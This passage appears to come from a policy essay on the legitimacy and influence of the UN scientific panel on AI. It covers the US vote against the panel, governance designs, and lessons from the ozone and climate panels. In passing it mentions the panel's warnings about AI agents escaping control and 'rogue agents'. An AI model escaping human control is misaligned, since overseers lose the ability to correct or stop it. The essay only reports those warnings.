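| An equal say in decisions | 0.256 |

All six effects were statistically significant, so both procedures and results matter. An equal say, the quality closest to representation, had the smallest effect, but the differences between the effects are too small for their ranking to mean much. The results also varied by subject. Five of the six statements raised confidence in the IMF, while none had a significant effect for climate change. One explanation Dellmuth and colleagues consider is that people expect less of an organisation with little power. If so, better procedures might do little to raise public support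 for the UN Panel, which has no decision-making power.

Officials and other leaders may think differently from the public. *Explaining elite perceptions of legitimacy in global governance* (Verhaegen, Scholte and Tallberg, 2021) surveyed 860 of them and found that those satisfied with how democratic, effective and fair an organisation was tended to see it as more legitimate. This is only a correlation, and people who already like an organisation may rate everything about it more highly.

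Leaders also influence the public. *Elite communication and the popular legitimacy of international organizations* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2020) reports an experiment with almost 10,000 people in three countries. Messages from governments and civil society groups changed opinions more than messages from international organisations themselves, and criticism had more effect than praise. An American president's attack on the UN Panel would therefore probably influence Americans more than the Panel's own defence.

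In December 2025, for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety ahead of innovation than one that did the reverse. The preference for international over national rules was only about a quarter as large. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules, Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference. The American government's emphasis on innovation therefore goes against its public's preference for safety, but it is not defying a clear public demand for international rules.

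People preferred international rules more strongly for AI in warfare than for AI in workplaces or policing. Governments excluded military AI from the UN Panel's mandate, so the Panel cannot study the area where people most want countries to cooperate.

### The vote on the UN Panel

The General Assembly created the Panel by consensus in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the United States demanded a vote that day on another resolution, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and was the only country to vote against it. The United States was therefore willing to oppose a resolution alone, but it did not demand a vote on the Panel until February 2026, when the Assembly had to appoint the members.

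The American delegate based her country's opposition on sovereignty. The United Nations' meeting summary, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, quotes her calling the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) also quotes her as saying that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate".

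The Panel cannot regulate or dictate anything, so this objection does not fit its current mandate. It makes more sense as a worry about the future, because the Panel's findings feed into a Dialogue that is due to seek "common understandings" in 2027. The objection also fits a wider retreat from international expert bodies. In January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC and IPBES, the climate and biodiversity panels.

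The United States has not rejected every UN body that deals with technology. Its *Explanation of vote* on a 2025 resolution about the UN cyber talks recognised the significance of the Global Mechanism but warned against "exorbitant" new costs. Cyber security is closer to what the United States regards as the UN's core work. The Mechanism also decides by consensus, so the United States can block anything it dislikes, whereas it has no veto over the Panel's reports.

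The Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote, which is common in the Assembly and does not necessarily indicate opposition. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

A government can accept an institution and still object to one of its members. When Ukraine abstained, its delegate supported the Panel but expressed "serious reservations" about an expert Russia had nominated, who he said helped to manage a state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour but asked the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those rules.

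### How far should governments guide the experts?

The Group of 77, which speaks for 134 developing countries, regretted that the United States had forced a vote. It supported the Panel because it wanted developing countries to have a fair say in how the world governs AI. China asked the Panel to make capacity-building a "core issue" and to take account of countries at different stages of development. Iran wanted the Panel to hear developing countries and give them impartial advice.

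These countries had wanted more influence over the Panel than they got. According to their former negotiator Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, they proposed a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration and governance. They also wanted a larger role in nominating experts. Northern governments strongly opposed any channel that might let governments influence the Panel. Both sides agreed that the Panel needed protection from large technology companies.

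The developing countries' proposal, as Oweke describes it, would have given governments less control than the IPCC's line-by-line approval does. They could have helped set the rules without changing any findings. But that role would also have made it easier for them to press for changes in the text. The North's position left the governments that most wanted the Panel with little control over whether it answers their questions.

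When the co-chairs briefed the Assembly in June 2026, the Group of 77 asked what "concrete recommendation" the Panel was considering on fair access to technology, and how countries could overcome intellectual property barriers, according to UN Transcripts. The Panel may not prescribe policy, so it could only review the evidence on such measures. The Arab Group supported the Panel but stressed each state's sovereign right to make its own AI policy. The EU asked how the Panel would, without exceeding its mandate, tell governments that a finding clearly called for action.

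Supporters also take different messages from the same report. Bengio, in a statement reported in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), emphasised that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. A Chinese academic commentary, Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), instead praises the Panel for putting the Global South at the centre of governance. It also calls for shared ownership, because the Panel's donors are mostly rich countries. Because the report covers topics from farming to rogue agents, every government can find something in it to support and easily ignore the rest.

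### What does American opposition cost?

The American vote has probably done limited damage to the Panel's legitimacy, because few countries followed it. Desmarais points out in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* that the Panel still has two American members, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, a retired University of Colorado professor. They serve in a personal capacity, so their government cannot simply recall them.

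The loss of information could matter more. According to Fudan University's summary of the July report, the United States produced about 59 significant models in 2025, more than half of the global total. The Panel cannot demand test results from the developers of these models. The American government could encourage companies to share them, and could share some results from its own testing institute, but a government that denies the Panel's right to exist has little reason to do either.

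The lack of American support most weakens the Panel's effect on policy, because the United States has the most direct authority over the leading developers. The findings could still influence those companies through the laws of American states or of the EU, where the companies also do business. But that takes longer, and a company facing conflicting demands may follow its home government. The Panel does gain some freedom, since it has no reason to soften its findings for the sake of American support.

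A different design probably would not have won the United States over. Its delegate objected to the Panel "as currently constituted", but her main objection was that the UN should not be doing this work at all. Giving governments more control would not have addressed that objection, and it might have given a hostile American government a way to obstruct the reports.

### Two ways to combine rigour and ownership

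Before the UN settled on its design, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that no single report could be fast, rigorous, broad and politically acceptable. They recommended two reports that would together involve governments without letting them control the science. The UN would run a process like the IPCC's, in which governments and scientists produced a broad report together over several years. Independent scientists would separately assess the risks of the most advanced AI every year, perhaps under the OECD, the International Science Council or the network of AI safety institutes.

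Governments ended up with two reports but did not divide the work this way. The International AI Safety Report is roughly the scientists' report that Pouget and colleagues wanted. The UN Panel covers the broad range of subjects they had in mind, but it also reports every year, and governments do not help write its findings. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a scientist-led UN process might weaken the message on risks while failing to use the UN's main advantage, its ability to involve every government. Their concern about a weaker message seems overstated, given how prominently the Panel warned about AI agents escaping control. Their concern about government involvement was more accurate.

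Pouget and colleagues also suggested that the two reports share some advisers or staff. Bengio now chairs one and co-chairs the other, which makes coordination easier but makes the reports less independent of each other. If governments lost confidence in him, they would trust both reports less.

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) places governments and experts in separate layers of one organisation. The General Assembly would elect 40 states to a council for three years. The council would approve a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to government or industry, and that committee would appoint four specialist working groups. The experts would draft the annual report, and their text would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it. A state that disagreed with a passage could add a dissenting footnote.

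This would solve one of the IPCC's problems. A single state, or even a group of ten, could not delete a sentence, because a change would need 27 of the 40 votes. The footnotes would let governments record their objections without holding up the report. As a precedent, Ireland's representative added a dissent to the interim International AI Safety Report, expressing concern that its tone was "excessively negative".

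The weakness of Morse and colleagues' plan is that 27 governments on the council could overrule the scientists. IPCC authors can reject wording that contradicts their chapters, but the plan's experts could not. The Group of 77 makes up 69% of the UN's membership. With the same share of the council, it would hold about 28 seats, enough to rewrite a passage if its members voted together. This might never happen, because they often disagree and the plan encourages the election of leading AI countries. The working groups would also publish their own reports beforehand, so readers could see what the council had changed. Adopting the IPCC's rule that changes must match the underlying evidence would be a simple further safeguard.

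### How the ozone panels influence decisions

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 gives experts a more direct role in decisions than any of these designs. Governments agreed to halve their production and use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. These chemicals, used in fridges, foams and spray cans, damage the ozone layer. Governments also agreed to review the limits at least every four years from 1990, using advice from expert panels.

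There are now three panels. One assesses the ozone layer, one the effects of ozone loss on people and nature, and one the available technology and its costs. The technology panel includes engineers from companies that make or use the chemicals, because they know which substitutes work. In 1989 the experts on technology reported that countries could cut the main CFCs by at least 95% by 2000. In 1990 governments agreed to end production by that year, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for developed countries.

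Governments don't need to negotiate and ratify a new agreement to tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers. They try to reach consensus, but a two-thirds majority is enough if it includes most of the developing countries and most of the developed countries that vote. The change then binds every party to the treaty. An expert finding can therefore lead to a new legal limit fairly quickly, although governments still make the decision.

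The technology panel also advises on exemptions. Under rules agreed in 1992, a use counts as essential only if health, safety or the functioning of society depends on it and no feasible alternative exists. A government submits a request, the panel examines it, and the parties to the treaty decide. For 1994, the parties approved no new production of halons, a group of firefighting chemicals, because the experts had found enough alternatives and recycled stock. But they allowed CFCs in asthma inhalers for years, until manufacturers had developed other propellants.

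The panels are useful because they answer narrow questions that governments have to settle anyway. A country that wants an exemption has to give the experts evidence about its alternatives. If the panel finds that an alternative works, the country must either explain why it can't use that alternative or give up the request.

### Were the substitutes simply cheap?

Some scholars think the experts deserve less credit. They argue that governments banned CFCs because it was in their interest, and that companies went along because they could sell the substitutes. The economist Scott Barrett cited an American government estimate that cutting CFCs would cost the United States $21 billion. The benefits, mainly fewer deaths from skin cancer, would be worth about $1.4 trillion, or about 65 times the cost, even if no other country acted. With benefits that large, the United States hardly needed an expert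 panel to persuade it to act.

DuPont, the largest producer, also earned only about 2% of its revenue from CFCs and was well placed to develop replacements. But the timing of its change of position suggests that science mattered too. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told three American senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. On 15 March an international group of scientists organised by NASA reported that the ozone layer was thinning over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

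The estimate Barrett cites also depended on experts, because nobody could value the avoided cancers without knowing how CFCs affected the ozone layer. Some substitutes became cheap only after governments set limits. DuPont had largely stopped looking for them in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the treaty, credits the technology panels with much of the later progress. Engineers from rival companies shared solutions on the panels and showed governments that faster cuts were possible.

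The pesticide methyl bromide is a good test of the two accounts because the same treaty and panels covered it, but farmers found it harder to replace. Developed countries were supposed to stop using it by 2005, except for critical uses. The United States asked for large exemptions for crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Governments could not agree on the requests in 2003, so they held an extra meeting in 2004 and allowed American farmers to use about 35% as much in 2005 as in 1991. The exemptions shrank over the following decade, but the system worked much more slowly when substitutes were expensive or less effective.

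The rival account seems right about when governments act, but it leaves out what the experts contributed. Although they could not greatly lower the cost of an expensive change, they showed that the problem was real and found substitutes sooner than governments would have on their own.

The panels remained influential long after the main decisions. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had risen unexpectedly, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions fell sharply by 2019. The findings were embarrassing, but China had already accepted the ban and had little to gain from defending illegal factories.

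### Why climate assessments have had less effect

IPCC reports have influenced policy, sometimes directly. In October 2018, days after the IPCC published its report on 1.5°C of warming, the British government asked its climate advisers whether to change its target for 2050. The advisers recommended cutting net greenhouse gas emissions to zero by that year, and Parliament made this law in June 2019. But global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60% higher in 2024 than in 1990, the year of the IPCC's first report.

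Weak science does not explain why governments have been slower to phase out fossil fuels than CFCs. Fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy, whereas CFCs were a small part of the economy that a few companies controlled. Under the Paris agreement, each country also chooses its own target, so none has to ask for an exemption from a common limit. The IPCC can explain what a target would require, but it does not decide whether a particular power station is essential. Countries have built solar power much faster since it became cheap, which also suggests that cost matters more than the quality of the reports.

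AI is more like climate change than CFCs in these respects. Governments have not agreed on limits, many of them expect AI to make their countries richer, and some safeguards could slow down a company trying to stay ahead of its rivals. The UN Panel therefore cannot expect to be as influential as the ozone panels were just because its science is good.

### Have AI assessments changed laws or policies?

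The clearest case so far of governments accepting an expert body's advice is the creation of the UN Panel. Governments wrote the UN advisory body's proposals for a panel and a dialogue into the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, the same month the advisory body published them. However, negotiators were already discussing a panel before the advisory body finished its final report, and creating an institution is easier than regulating an industry.

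International assessments have also guided research. In 2025 scientists meeting in Singapore used the International AI Safety Report as a starting point for a list of research priorities. The report's influence on regulation is harder to measure because the same people often work on both. Bengio and Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the 2025 edition, also helped lead the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They would have brought much of the same knowledge to the code even without the report.

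The link between advice and law is clearer in California, although the experts there advised a state governor rather than an international body. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. In June 2025 they recommended more transparency from developers, a system for reporting incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. That September, Newsom signed a law containing all three, which his office said built on the experts' report. He had asked for the advice when he needed to decide what to do next, and the new law placed fewer demands on companies than the bill he had vetoed.

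The UN Panel published its first report in July 2026, so it is too early to expect much from it. There will be better evidence of its influence by the second Dialogue in May 2027. The strongest evidence would be a government citing one of the Panel's findings when changing a policy it had previously defended.
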